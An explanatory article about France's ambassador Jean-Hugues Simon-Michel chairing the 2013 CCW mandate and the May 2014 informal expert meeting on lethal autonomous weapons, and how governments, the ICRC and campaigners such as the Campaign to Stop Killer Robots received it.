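# How Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel's handling of the first UN talks on autonomous weapons was received

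## What did Simon-Michel do, and what could a chair decide?

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel was France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva, when governments first agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons. The talks took place under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2013 he chaired the annual meeting of the CCW's member states, which accepted his proposal to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems". He then chaired the talks, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and wrote the report on them.

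The CCW had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons at the time. One common description came from Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria who was then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. According to UN Geneva's (2013) summary of his address to the Human Rights Council, he described them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

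Governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups all assessed the talks. Some of what they praised or criticised was Simon-Michel's own work, but some resulted from rules that no chair could change.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980. The main treaty holds only general provisions, while the bans and restrictions are in protocols attached to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left by wars. States choose which protocols to accept. Under the treaty text in the 2005 *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a state must accept at least two when it joins, and a new protocol enters into force six months after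 twenty states have consented to it.

Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is the most relevant precedent here. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon, and people who wanted early action on autonomous weapons constantly cited it. In October 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called it a "pertinent example" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *More states speak out at UN*, 2013). But Protocol IV bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, not their development or stockpiling, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The Campaign wanted a ban on the development, production and use of autonomous weapons, so an exact copy of the 1995 protocol would have fallen well short of its demands.

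CCW states decide by consensus, which is less demanding than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus exists when no state formally objects. A government that dislikes parts of a text can therefore let it pass and put its reservations on the record. A single government can also block a text by objecting. If the CCW cannot agree, states may negotiate elsewhere, as those that wanted bans on landmines and cluster munitions did.

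The legal basis for this rule is weak. In *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, Elvira Rosert argues that consensus in the CCW is more a tradition than a written requirement. Delegates adopted the treaty without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. Later meetings followed that example, although the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that leaving the question undecided in this way set no rule for the future. On Rosert's reading, the member states could switch to majority voting. A chair could not make that change for them, and Simon-Michel worked within the existing practice.

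### From an informal meeting to a protocol

On paper the route to a new protocol is short. Under Article 8 of the treaty any party may propose one, and if a majority of the parties agrees (at least eighteen of them), the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. In practice governments prefer to approach the matter in stages, and for autonomous weapons the stages look like this:

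| Stage | Who approves the result | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Informal meeting of experts | Nobody: the chair reports in his or her own name | A summary of the discussion |
| Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) | The group itself, by consensus | Agreed conclusions and recommendations to the member states |
| Negotiations under a negotiating mandate | The negotiating states, by consensus | A draft legal text |
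| Protocol | The adopting conference, by consensus; each state then decides whether to join | Binding law for the states that consent |

All the member states have to agree before the process moves to the next stage, so a single government can halt it at any point. They can also stop between two stages. In 2023, for example, they told the GGE to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, which goes beyond discussion but leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* sets out the task in full.

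Nobody has to approve the chair's report of an informal meeting, so nobody can block it, and the chair can record an idea that only a handful of states support. But the report commits no government to anything. A GGE, which is more formal, can adopt conclusions only if every participating state agrees. The states agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, but a GGE may also end without any conclusions.

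Expert talks at the CCW had led to a new protocol before. The protocol on explosive remnants of war was adopted in November 2003, after two years of work by government experts. When Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, addressed the CCW in November 2013, she called the proposed mandate "the first step on to a ladder" and hoped it would lead to a sixth protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

### How the subject reached the CCW

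Scholars had been pressing for a debate since at least 2009, when a group of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Governments mostly ignored them. When an earlier UN Special Rapporteur raised the issue in 2010, the response was largely silence, as the lawyer Sarah Knuckey recalls in Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013).

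That changed within about a year. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a pre-emptive ban. Heyns followed in April 2013 with a report to the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body. He asked states for a moratorium. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York* (2013), he also asked for a high-level panel to propose an international framework. The Campaign launched in London, also in April 2013.

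Twenty states responded to Heyns when he presented his report on 30 May 2013. None opposed further discussion. Pakistan wanted a ban, and the United Kingdom alone rejected both a ban and a moratorium, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). Several delegations doubted that the Council was the right place. The European Union and Austria preferred the UN's arms control forums, and the United States thought the issues went beyond the Council's core expertise. The Campaign's note from the time names only Brazil and France as suggesting the CCW. Wareham's later *Report on Activities* (2014) adds Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

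Heyns wanted both human rights bodies and disarmament bodies to address the subject, partly because a repressive government might use such weapons against its own opponents. The CCW covers armed conflict, including civil war, but its first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a CCW protocol could fail to address much of what worried Heyns.

On 8 October 2013, in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the French delegation called for talks in "an appropriate disarmament forum" with military, legal and technical expertise and all the states concerned. At a side event on 21 October, France said that it had been consulting other governments and would propose a mandate in November. On 30 October, speaking as chair of the coming CCW meeting, the French delegation told the Committee that the CCW met those criteria. By then Simon-Michel was both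 advocating the idea and due to preside over the decision on it.

Other governments already knew roughly what he had in mind. On 29 October the Netherlands backed the CCW chair's proposal for an informal discussion. The United States said it supported an "informal, exploratory discussion" and was helping to formulate the mandate, so the modest format had American support two weeks before the meeting opened. It is unclear from these statements whether France would have liked something stronger.

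### What the mandate left to the chair

Simon-Michel held informal consultations and put his text forward on 11 November. It provided for a three-day meeting, as Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, reported from Geneva. The member states, of which there were then 117, adopted a mandate on 15 November after some disputes over the drafting. Its terms were short:

- The chairperson would convene an informal meeting of experts for four days, from 13 to 16 May 2014.
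- The subject was "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", in the context of the CCW's objectives and purposes.
- The chairperson would submit a report to the member states' next annual meeting "under his own responsibility", and it had to reflect the discussions objectively.

The text does not mention a ban, regulation or negotiations. On the day of the decision, Knuckey noted in Just Security that the meeting was not itself aimed at legal regulation, though it could be a first step.

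Simon-Michel had the most influence before the decision of 15 November, which was taken without a vote, when he chose what to propose and whom to sound out, and again afterwards, when he had to plan the meeting. The mandate fixed the dates and the subject but left the programme open. The provisional agenda, CCW (2014), divides the four days into a general debate, sessions on technology, ethics, law and military operations, and a final day for summing up. It lists seventeen outside experts to start the discussions. They included Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thought that such weapons might save civilian lives, and Noel Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, who thought that they could not comply with the laws of war. The programme determined which questions got half a day and which arguments delegates heard first. For many governments in 2014, these were the first expert arguments on the subject that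 their diplomats had heard in a UN meeting.

Simon-Michel shared the chairing with diplomats from Germany, Brazil, Mali and Sierra Leone. They acted as "friends of the chair", the usual term for colleagues who run part of a meeting on the chair's behalf. He chaired the general debate, the military session and the closing day himself.

The report was the most personal of Simon-Michel's tasks. Delegations saw a draft on the last afternoon but, Wareham explains, did not debate it, because it was the chair's responsibility and no state had to endorse it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cites the final version of 11 June 2014 under his own name. The mandate limited his freedom, however, by obliging him to report, and to do so objectively. Wareham wrote that he had sole responsibility for telling the member states what had happened "and where to go next", but the mandate they adopted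 did not include the second task. He could describe the options that delegations had raised but had no mandate to choose one.

Three things were outside his control. He could not guarantee the mandate's adoption, because a single objection would have blocked it. Human Rights Watch reminded delegates in November 2013 that the same annual meeting had decided against work on incendiary weapons the year before, so a refusal was a real possibility. He also could not give the meeting's results legal force. Finally, the member states would decide the next step, as UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) made clear on the closing day. In November 2014, under a different chair, Poland's ambassador Remigiusz Henczel, they approved another informal meeting of up to five days, with a mandate worded almost the same as the first. Reaching Critical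 Will, a disarmament monitoring project, reproduced the text.

In an e-mail to Arms Control Today on 25 November 2013, quoted in part in the magazine's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013), Simon-Michel called the May meeting "a first step toward building a common understanding of the questions raised". He said it was "too early to say" what the final result would be, but he expected the report and the exchange of views to enable member states to take "an informed decision" in November 2014 on how to continue. These aims were modest, matched the mandate closely and were some way short of a sixth protocol. Judging him by them means asking whether delegates left better informed and whether the talks continued, while campaigners looked for movement towards a ban.

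### Who judged him, and with what interests

The organisations that commented most on the talks were closely connected. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch while coordinating the Campaign. At the CCW meeting in November 2013, a Human Rights Watch speaker delivered its statement and then passed her the microphone to speak for the Campaign. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and civilian harm, was another founding member and sat on the Campaign's steering committee. When all three welcome the same decision, their statements are therefore closer to one shared opinion than to three independent ones.

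Some of the reporting also came from people with ties to the Campaign. Wareham's account is the most detailed record of the May meeting used here. She wrote it as the Campaign's coordinator, drawing on notes by colleagues at Human Rights Watch and Reaching Critical Will. Reaching Critical Will is a project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, whose Beatrice Fihn had delivered the Campaign's first UN statement. ICRAC, also a Campaign member, supplied two of the seventeen speakers on Simon-Michel's agenda, and Knuckey disclosed that she occasionally advised it on legal questions. These ties matter more for the writers' judgments than for their facts, many of which, such as the wording of the mandate, are easy to check against official texts.

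The ICRC was separate from the Campaign, but it had long been involved with the convention. Its expert meetings in the 1970s laid the groundwork for the CCW, and it says its initiatives helped bring about the protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) records that it held its own expert meeting on the subject in March 2014 and presented the highlights at Simon-Michel's meeting in May.

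Governments had the most direct interest, because any new rule would bind their own armed forces. In October 2013 the United States said that the CCW's members included states that had built autonomous functions into weapons or were considering it, and saw this as an advantage of the forum. Governments' compliments to the chair also carry somewhat less weight because speakers at such meetings routinely thank the chair. Laura Boillot of Article 36 did so in the opening lines of her *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (Boillot, 2014), before the discussion had properly begun.

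## How was the 2013 mandate received?

No government publicly opposed the mandate, and campaigners who wanted far more than a four-day discussion welcomed it. The disagreements in November 2013 were about how long the talks should last, which weapons they should cover and whether other UN bodies should work on the subject too.

### The week of 11–15 November

The provisional agenda for the annual meeting (United Nations, 2013) had no item on autonomous weapons. It listed mines other than anti-personnel mines, followed by routine matters such as attracting new members to the convention and checking compliance. Simon-Michel introduced the new subject through informal consultations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *2013 Meeting of States Parties* (2013), the parties to two of the CCW's protocols were meeting from Monday to Wednesday, which left only Thursday and Friday for the annual meeting.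 He presented his draft, which proposed three days of talks, on the Monday.

Eighteen states replied to the draft mandate, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013). Almost all explicitly supported it and none opposed it. Pakistan came closest to the Campaign's position, pointing out that the CCW had banned weapons pre-emptively before. The United States wanted as much time as possible for the talks. Several governments complained that nobody knew exactly which weapons were at issue, but they took this as a reason for experts to start work. Simon-Michel said he had deliberately kept the mandate broad because states were only beginning to define the problem.

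The Campaign had an interest in reporting wide support, but other evidence supports its account. Gandenberger, who followed the meeting for Reaching Critical Will, names 31 states and the European Union as backers of an informal meeting. Her list includes the United States, China, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, five of the six countries that the Campaign considered advanced in developing such weapons. It omits the sixth, Russia, but it gives only examples, and the one Russian intervention she mentions was a request for different dates. Many of these governments were new to the subject. By the Campaign's count, 30 countries had spoken publicly on it between May and the end of October, and 44 had done so by 15 November.

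Midway through the week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Seize the opportunity for action* reported that no state had announced an objection but warned that agreement was still not guaranteed. The states adopted the meeting's final report, which included the mandate, at 4:47 on Friday afternoon. By then the planned talks had grown from three days to four. Campaigners in the room applauded, and Human Rights Watch (2014) recalled that members of the Campaign had "literally cheered".

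### What the drafting disputes were about

India asked for the discussion to take place "in the context of the objectives and purposes" of the CCW, and the other states accepted the addition. In *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma* (2013), Varma did not explain the phrase, but his description of the convention suggests why India wanted it. He said that the CCW weighs humanitarian concerns against the military necessity of weapons, and that it is the only universal forum that brings together all the main users and producers. On that understanding, the added words require delegates to consider the military usefulness of autonomous weapons as well as the harm they might do. They also make it easier to exclude topics the convention does not cover, such as use by the police.

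Varma, speaking for India, supported a "discussion mandate" and an exchange of views "without prejudice to any viewpoint". A year later, India (2014) was content to continue with the same mandate and said that any controls should not widen the technology gap between states. Supporters of a ban could also accept India's wording, because the convention exists to prohibit or restrict weapons. Australia (2013) described the convention's task in those terms at the meeting where Varma spoke.

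The words "emerging technologies" caused more disagreement. Cuba wanted to delete them, but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed a compromise, mentioning "existing" as well as "emerging" technologies in the mandate. That also failed, and the original wording stayed.

Gandenberger does not report these governments' reasons, but the wording made a practical difference. Without the two words, the mandate would have covered "questions related to lethal autonomous weapons systems", and a delegation could have argued that this included weapons already in service. China's version would have clearly included them. With "emerging" alone, a government could reply that its present arsenal was not under discussion, which was safer for a country whose weapons already had autonomous functions. In November the United States described the subject of the talks as "future systems that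 operate without human intervention".

The word "emerging" in the mandate was awkward for campaigners. It was consistent with the press material of Human Rights Watch and the Campaign, which both stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and this made a pre-emptive ban possible. But if the talks ignored existing weapons, delegates would lose the most concrete evidence of how much human control was already disappearing. Only ICRAC raised this objection in writing.

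China, Russia and Belarus also asked for different dates, without success. No state blocked the mandate over any of these points, although China and Cuba had both lost an argument about its scope.

### Praise for the chair and praise for the decision

Much of the praise for Simon-Michel himself dates from 14 November, the day before the states decided on the mandate. Human Rights Watch thanked him for his "leadership and vision on this issue". Article 36 (2013) welcomed his proposal and told him, "we admire your work and the work of your team". Such courtesies are routine, and Human Rights Watch used the same speech to ask for a longer meeting.

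The more specific compliments are better evidence. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham*, Wareham (2013) thanked him and his team for "intense work" on the text that week and in the months before. India's Varma expressed appreciation for the informal consultations and seminars the chair had organised to help delegations learn about the subject before the meeting. India and the Campaign had little in common, since India did not share the aim of a ban, but both had watched him prepare. Australia congratulated "France's work to support engagement", which credits the country rather than the ambassador.

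After the mandate was adopted on Friday, praise went mainly to the decision itself. Steve Goose, the arms director of Human Rights Watch (2013), called it "a major leap forward" for efforts to ban the weapons pre-emptively. The press release quoting him does not mention Simon-Michel. Goose also said that governments had recognised the need for urgent action, but they had agreed only to discuss questions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the decision "historic" in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) and thanked Simon-Michel by name "for his work to secure the mandate". No other organisation credited him so directly with the result.

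These speakers admired Simon-Michel for his diplomacy, including the months of consultation, the seminars and the drafting. They did not claim that he had produced a strong text. The campaigners among them valued the mandate mostly for what might follow it. Human Rights Watch said that a sixth protocol prohibiting fully autonomous weapons would be the most important achievement in the CCW's history, and the Campaign urged states to return in November 2014 and agree to negotiate a ban. The Campaign was not committed to the CCW as the forum, and wrote in its review of the year that the choice between a sixth protocol and a treaty negotiated outside the UN "really is not the question".

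### What the critics wanted changed

The most common complaint was about time. Human Rights Watch called five days the minimum for a complicated subject that the CCW had never discussed, and asked delegates not to settle for three. ICRAC made the same request. Both groups supported a ban. The United States, though sceptical of new rules, also wanted a long meeting to allow "serious, meaningful reflection" on law, policy and technology. The final mandate provided for four days.

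ICRAC went further than the other organisations and proposed four changes to the draft:

- **All autonomous weapons, not just "lethal" ones.** Weapons described as less than lethal could still cause unnecessary suffering. Systems that attack only equipment could also be destabilising, particularly if they reacted to one another in ways that nobody had foreseen.
- **Existing technology as well as "emerging" technology.** The draft might discourage states from examining present-day forerunners of autonomous weapons that already raised humanitarian questions.
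- **A Group of Governmental Experts in place of an informal meeting.** ICRAC welcomed the informal meeting but thought that the more formal format would show that states took the matter seriously.
- **Five days instead of three.** The legal and ethical questions were too complex for a shorter meeting.

ICRAC's published statement shows that the spoken version ended before its list of four requested changes. People in the room therefore heard ICRAC welcome the draft but not its objections, which it submitted only in writing. The states adopted none of the four changes in full, and only the request for more time is even partly recognizable in the final text.

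The objection to "lethal" was probably the most far-reaching. The word limits the subject to weapons designed to kill, while ICRAC was concerned with how weapons choose their targets. An unmanned system that destroys radar stations without human approval could start a war without being designed to kill anyone. Human Rights Watch was less worried about the wording. After states adopted the mandate, it judged the text broad enough to cover the development, production and use of the weapons, along with the ethical, technical and legal issues. The two organisations were addressing somewhat different questions, since Human Rights Watch was considering which issues delegates could raise about fully autonomous weapons and ICRAC was considering which weapons the mandate covered.

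Austria and Brazil accepted the CCW as a suitable forum but insisted that its work should not stop other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting within their own mandates. Brazil also drew attention to the report that Heyns had written for the Council. Article 36 hoped that discussions there would continue, Human Rights Watch wanted other forums to take up the subject urgently, and ICRAC said that the dialogue need not be confined to the CCW. None of this required a change to Simon-Michel's draft, which did not reserve the subject for the CCW. The worry was that diplomats who disliked the human rights debate could now say that Geneva's arms control experts were dealing with the matter.

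Article 36 also urged states to concentrate on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks", because a debate about hypothetical future machines could go on without ever addressing the principle at stake. The mandate neither adopted nor excluded this approach, and how much attention it received would depend on how the May meeting was planned.

### The Red Cross kept to the law

The ICRC also spoke at the November meeting. According to Gandenberger's one-sentence summary, it said it was unclear whether anyone could ever use autonomous weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, given how little human control they would involve. She does not report that the ICRC judged the mandate or Simon-Michel, or that it called for a ban.

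The ICRC was still considering its position in 2013 and consulting others about the legal implications, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*. It had sent an observer to the Campaign's first conference in London in April. In September it published answers to frequently asked questions, urging states to assess the possible human cost of the new technologies and their implications under humanitarian law. The wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement took a similar line. Davison and Sverre, in *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*, quote a 2013 resolution of the Movement's Council of Delegates that called on states to "fully consider the potential humanitarian impact" of the weapons. A meeting of experts was a natural place to do so, and the mandate was therefore much closer to what the ICRC was asking of governments at the time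 than to the Campaign's demands.

### Could he have got more?

The Campaign admitted that the mandate looked "underwhelming and unambitious" on paper. It defended the text by citing the consensus rule and the state of disarmament diplomacy in Geneva, where the Conference on Disarmament had done no substantive work since 1997. Varma recalled the disappointment of 2011, when the CCW's members failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions. Australia said that the convention needed to keep demonstrating its relevance. Many delegations so had a reason to want some agreement on a new subject, whatever they thought of autonomous weapons.

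That helped Simon-Michel seek a mandate for discussion, but not for negotiations. Australia and the United States had offered to support an exploratory discussion, though the Americans had added the condition "if the mandate is right". A draft that mentioned negotiations would have gone beyond what these two countries and India had said they supported, and any of the three could have blocked it.

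The case is weaker for the smaller improvements. The fourth day shows that the draft left some room for change, and since the United States was asking for the maximum time, a fifth may have been possible. It is harder to judge whether a GGE could have been agreed. ICRAC suggested one, but Gandenberger mentions no government that pressed for it that week, so there was no open test of whether anybody would have objected. There was clearly little room to include "existing" technologies, because Israel and the United States had already resisted the Cuban deletion, which would have had much the same effect.

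Wareham found it noteworthy that the proposal had met so little opposition. "Nobody's calling for the status quo," she told Arms Control Today on 20 November. This was too hopeful, since the United Kingdom had argued in May that existing international law was sufficient and still backed the talks in November. A government gave up almost nothing by agreeing to four days of discussion, even if it intended to oppose every new rule that came out of them.

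## How was the May 2014 meeting received?

Almost every government that spoke on the last day wanted the talks to continue, and campaigners called the meeting a success. The complaints concerned the choice of speakers and which weapons the talks were about.

Much of the detail comes from Wareham, who led the Campaign's delegation of 40 people. In her September 2014 report, she called her summaries of governments' speeches "thumbnail descriptions", not a complete record, but in places they are fuller than accounts from outside the Campaign. Writing for SIPRI, Boulanin and Grip state in *Humanitarian arms control* that Israel took no position in May. Wareham reports that Israel spoke on the third day, when it asked delegates to keep an "open mind" and argued that autonomous weapons might obey the law better than soldiers because they have no emotions.

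### Four days of talks

Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN Office at Geneva, opened the meeting. In his speech, published by Scoop (2014), a New Zealand news site, he congratulated the member states and Simon-Michel on taking up the subject. He also urged delegates to act pre-emptively to keep the decision to end life under human control, a position closer to the Campaign's than to that of most governments there.

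Thirty governments then gave opening statements, although France ran out of time and sent its own by e-mail. After lunch the Campaign and eight of its member organisations spoke. In the thematic sessions that followed, delegates responded to the experts' short talks with questions or statements.

Late on the first afternoon, the roboticists Arkin and Sharkey debated whether anyone should build autonomous weapons. Arkin called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and thought well-designed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers. He considered a ban premature but supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and knew whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. Sharkey replied that machines had no reliable method for telling soldiers from civilians, and that nobody could calculate how many civilian deaths a military advantage would justify. He also warned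 that rival machines would interact unpredictably.

When the floor opened for questions, the audience was silent for a while. Then Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace laureate and campaigner, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, worried about designing "even more lethal ways of killing". All the questions in Wareham's account went to Arkin, which suggests that the audience thought his case was the one that needed defending.

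On the first legal panel, Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli all thought that existing law could govern autonomous weapons, and Waxman called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. Pakistan remarked on the panel's "unanimous view" that the weapons were not inherently illegal. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that other legal experts disagreed, which was an indirect criticism of Simon-Michel's planning. The ICRC said that the talks rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". Heyns made a much more critical case the next morning, so the programme as a whole was less one-sided than that panel.

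Campaigners could also speak in the thematic sessions. The Campaign had its own nameplate for the first time, and each of its four side events drew more than 100 delegates. On the last day, 14 of the 26 governments that spoke acknowledged the role of civil society. Wareham wrote that this meeting, unlike earlier CCW meetings, used all its available time until the final afternoon, when it ended an hour early.

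### How many states came?

UN Geneva reported "record attendance" but gave no number. According to Wareham, the UN unit that supports the CCW counted 87 countries and called this a record for such a meeting. Human Rights Watch also gave 87, as did *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, a web post the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote as the meeting ended. But the post's breakdown, 71 parties and signatories plus 12 observers, adds up to 83. Wareham's report gives 87 in its overview but 86 in its main text (74 parties and signatories plus 12 observers).

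A late correction may explain part of the confusion. On the last afternoon, Simon-Michel added four states to the list of participants in his draft report, which matches the difference between 83 and 87. The Campaign may have taken its total from the corrected list and its breakdown from the earlier one, but that would not explain the figure of 86.

By any of these counts, more than 80 governments attended. About two dozen others registered but did not come, and more than 40 of the convention's 117 parties were absent. Despite the "record" turnout, Wareham counted only four governments that spoke publicly on the subject for the first time: the Czech Republic, Guatemala, Mali and Norway.

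### What governments and campaigners said

The Netherlands said that "never before" had a disarmament issue generated so much interest so quickly, and gave NGOs part of the credit. India called the meeting "a test case for CCW's ability to respond to emerging technology" and hoped that the convention would emerge stronger. Both spoke on the first day, before they could judge how the meeting had gone.

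The closing statements are a better guide to how the meeting went. China called the meeting "rich" and the subject "more complicated than expected", and its delegates wanted to consult their capital before deciding on next steps. The Czech Republic found the discussion "eye opening", though it rejected the comparison with blinding lasers. Italy said the meeting had met its expectations, while Russia left with "a lot more questions than answers". Governments with very different views of the weapons could all be content with the meeting because it didn't require them to make any decisions.

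Later assessments were similar. The following week, Møller told the Conference on Disarmament that the experts' meeting had been a "productive exchange of views" (UN Geneva, 2014). In November, the United States said that it was "pleased with the level of participation" and, in the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), that the discussion was "just beginning". The Arms Control Association was less enthusiastic, describing the result as "a mixture of urgency and uncertainty".

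Few of these comments were about Simon-Michel himself. The warmest personal thanks came from campaigners, who had met him in December 2013 to discuss his plans and had stayed in regular contact with his team. On the first day, after her thanks, Boillot said it was "promising" that governments were taking up the issue and hoped that delegations would explain how people controlled their existing weapons. On the last day ICRAC, which had two members among the speakers, thanked "the French Ambassador for convening this excellent meeting" (Sauer, 2014, *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*).

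Six months later the Campaign acknowledged "the excellent work by Ambassador Simon-Michel of France and his team" (Wareham, 2014, *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*). This tribute carries more weight than thanks offered during the meeting, because the Campaign had had time to judge the results. But the tribute was for organising the meeting, and in the same speech the Campaign hoped that the next talks would "dig deeper" and not repeat those of May.

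### The Red Cross and the dispute over existing weapons

The ICRC welcomed the meeting but disagreed with several leading governments about the subject of the talks. Its statement of 13 May defined autonomous weapons broadly, as any that can independently select and attack targets. Some were already in use, within tight limits on their tasks, targets and surroundings. The central issue for the ICRC was the possible loss of human control over the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, whatever type of force the weapon used.

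The ICRC put six questions to delegates:

- Which weapons should the discussions cover?
- What is "meaningful human control", and is the same degree of control necessary in all circumstances?
- What can states learn from weapons that already have some autonomy?
- How would greater autonomy affect compliance with humanitarian law? A less predictable weapon is harder to test, and a state may be unable to guarantee that it will operate lawfully.
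- Are the weapons necessary, if armed forces could do the same tasks by remote control?
- Are they compatible with the principles of humanity and the public conscience?

The ICRC spoke of "deep discomfort" with any weapon that places the use of force beyond human control. It reported that some participants at its expert meeting in March had argued for a ban, but it did not call for one itself.

The United Kingdom understood the discussions to exclude existing and remotely operated systems. The United States said, "we are here to discuss future technology", and Russia took the same view. France thought it too early to write a definition but described autonomy as a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and the capacity to adapt to a changing environment. Few if any weapons in service in 2014 could have met that description, so it kept existing arsenals out of the discussion, much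 as the word "emerging" in the mandate did. The ICRC's view would have required governments to explain how much control people still had over weapons they already owned.

Simon-Michel's own government was thus on one side of the argument, and Boulanin and Grip cite its statement on technical questions under his name. In that statement, France also defended the word "lethal", saying it helped to distinguish human from non-human targets. The ICRC objected that a weapon's lethality depends on how people use it and how vulnerable the victim is. Germany's ambassador chaired the technical session, so Simon-Michel was not presiding when France gave its view. Wareham records no complaint about his double role.

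In November the ICRC gave the May meeting measured praise. In *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), it said that the meeting had helped to improve understanding of the legal, ethical, technical and operational issues. It said the same of the expert meetings that it and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had held in March. It advised states to continue the talks in 2015 and to concentrate on current or foreseeable weapons that were "pushing the boundaries of human control", rather than on unrealistic scenarios. It also advised them to work out what adequate human control would be and to share their experience of legally reviewing weapons with autonomous functions. Much of this repeated its advice from May, which suggests that the ICRC thought delegates had spent too much time on unrealistic scenarios.

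### No women among the experts

All 18 expert presenters were men. Seventeen were on the provisional agenda, and the other was Youngwoon Park, a South Korean defence researcher. Norway said on the first day that it was disappointed to see so few women, if any, among the presenters, and Jody Williams made the same complaint. Heyns, the only presenter from an African institution, later called for all processes on autonomous weapons to include more women and more people from the Global South.

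Women chaired two of the sessions. Ambassador Aya Thiam Diallo of Mali became the first woman to speak from the podium when she opened the legal discussion on the second afternoon, and Ambassador Yvette Stevens of Sierra Leone chaired its second part. Both served as Simon-Michel's friends of the chair, so the gender imbalance in the choice of experts did not extend to every role he had to fill.

Wareham called the all-male list "one disappointing aspect of the otherwise successful meeting". Women from the Campaign's delegation met on 14 May to discuss how to respond. Just Security and the Campaign then published lists of women experts, and Article 36 began a list of men who pledged not to speak on all-male panels about humanitarian disarmament. In November the Campaign asked states to hear "the voices of men and women" in future talks.

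Wareham mentions no reply from Simon-Michel and does not say who nominated the speakers. Several worked for governments, which may have nominated them. Still, he was responsible for the programme, and this was the clearest criticism of anything within his control.

### What the chair reported

Simon-Michel's four-page draft went through with minimal changes, since no government had to endorse it. He corrected the list of participants and added the missing word "informal" to the title. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists statements only from the chair, Belarus and Poland for the concluding session.

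According to Wareham's summary of the report, most delegations thought they now understood the weapons better but found it too early to agree on a definition. The report identified one element that seemed relevant to autonomy, the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention. It also noted that the weapons might transform warfare, but that some speakers saw little interest in deploying them because armed forces would want to keep control of their operations.

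Most delegations also thought it was too early to say where the talks should lead. The report mentioned four options: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research and a pre-emptive ban. Only five states had called for a ban during the week: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. France had openly opposed a moratorium, arguing that it would hamper civilian research. Simon-Michel therefore included one option with little support and another that his own government rejected, which is good evidence that he took seriously his duty to report objectively. Boulanin and Grip write that member states received the report well at their November meeting.

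### Was there an "emerging consensus" on human control?

Campaigners read more agreement into the chair's report than its wording supports. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) calls meaningful human control "the primary point of common ground" at the meeting and argues that the chair's report reflects an "emerging consensus" around it. Wareham's report contains nearly identical sentences, so the two are not independent interpretations.

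According to both organisations' summaries of the relevant passage, many delegations said the concept could be useful for addressing autonomy, while others said it required further study. Support from "many" delegations is not consensus in the CCW, and a delegation can call a concept useful without accepting it as a rule.

Delegations agreed more widely on the general idea of human control. Germany's ambassador, summing up the technical sessions, reported a widespread understanding that people should always keep some sort of control, but said nobody had clearly defined that control. Switzerland spoke of "broad consensus" on the need for genuine human control. Even the United Kingdom, which had opposed a ban, said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons.

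The phrase itself was more controversial. The United States thought it did not capture everything people do when they develop and use a weapon, and preferred its own policy's wording, "appropriate" levels of human judgment. India called human control a "vague concept" that needed more discussion. Pakistan also found the notion "vague" and would not accept it as an alternative to a ban, according to Wareham's summary of its closing speech. Wareham nevertheless names the United States and India as the only governments that seemed hesitant.

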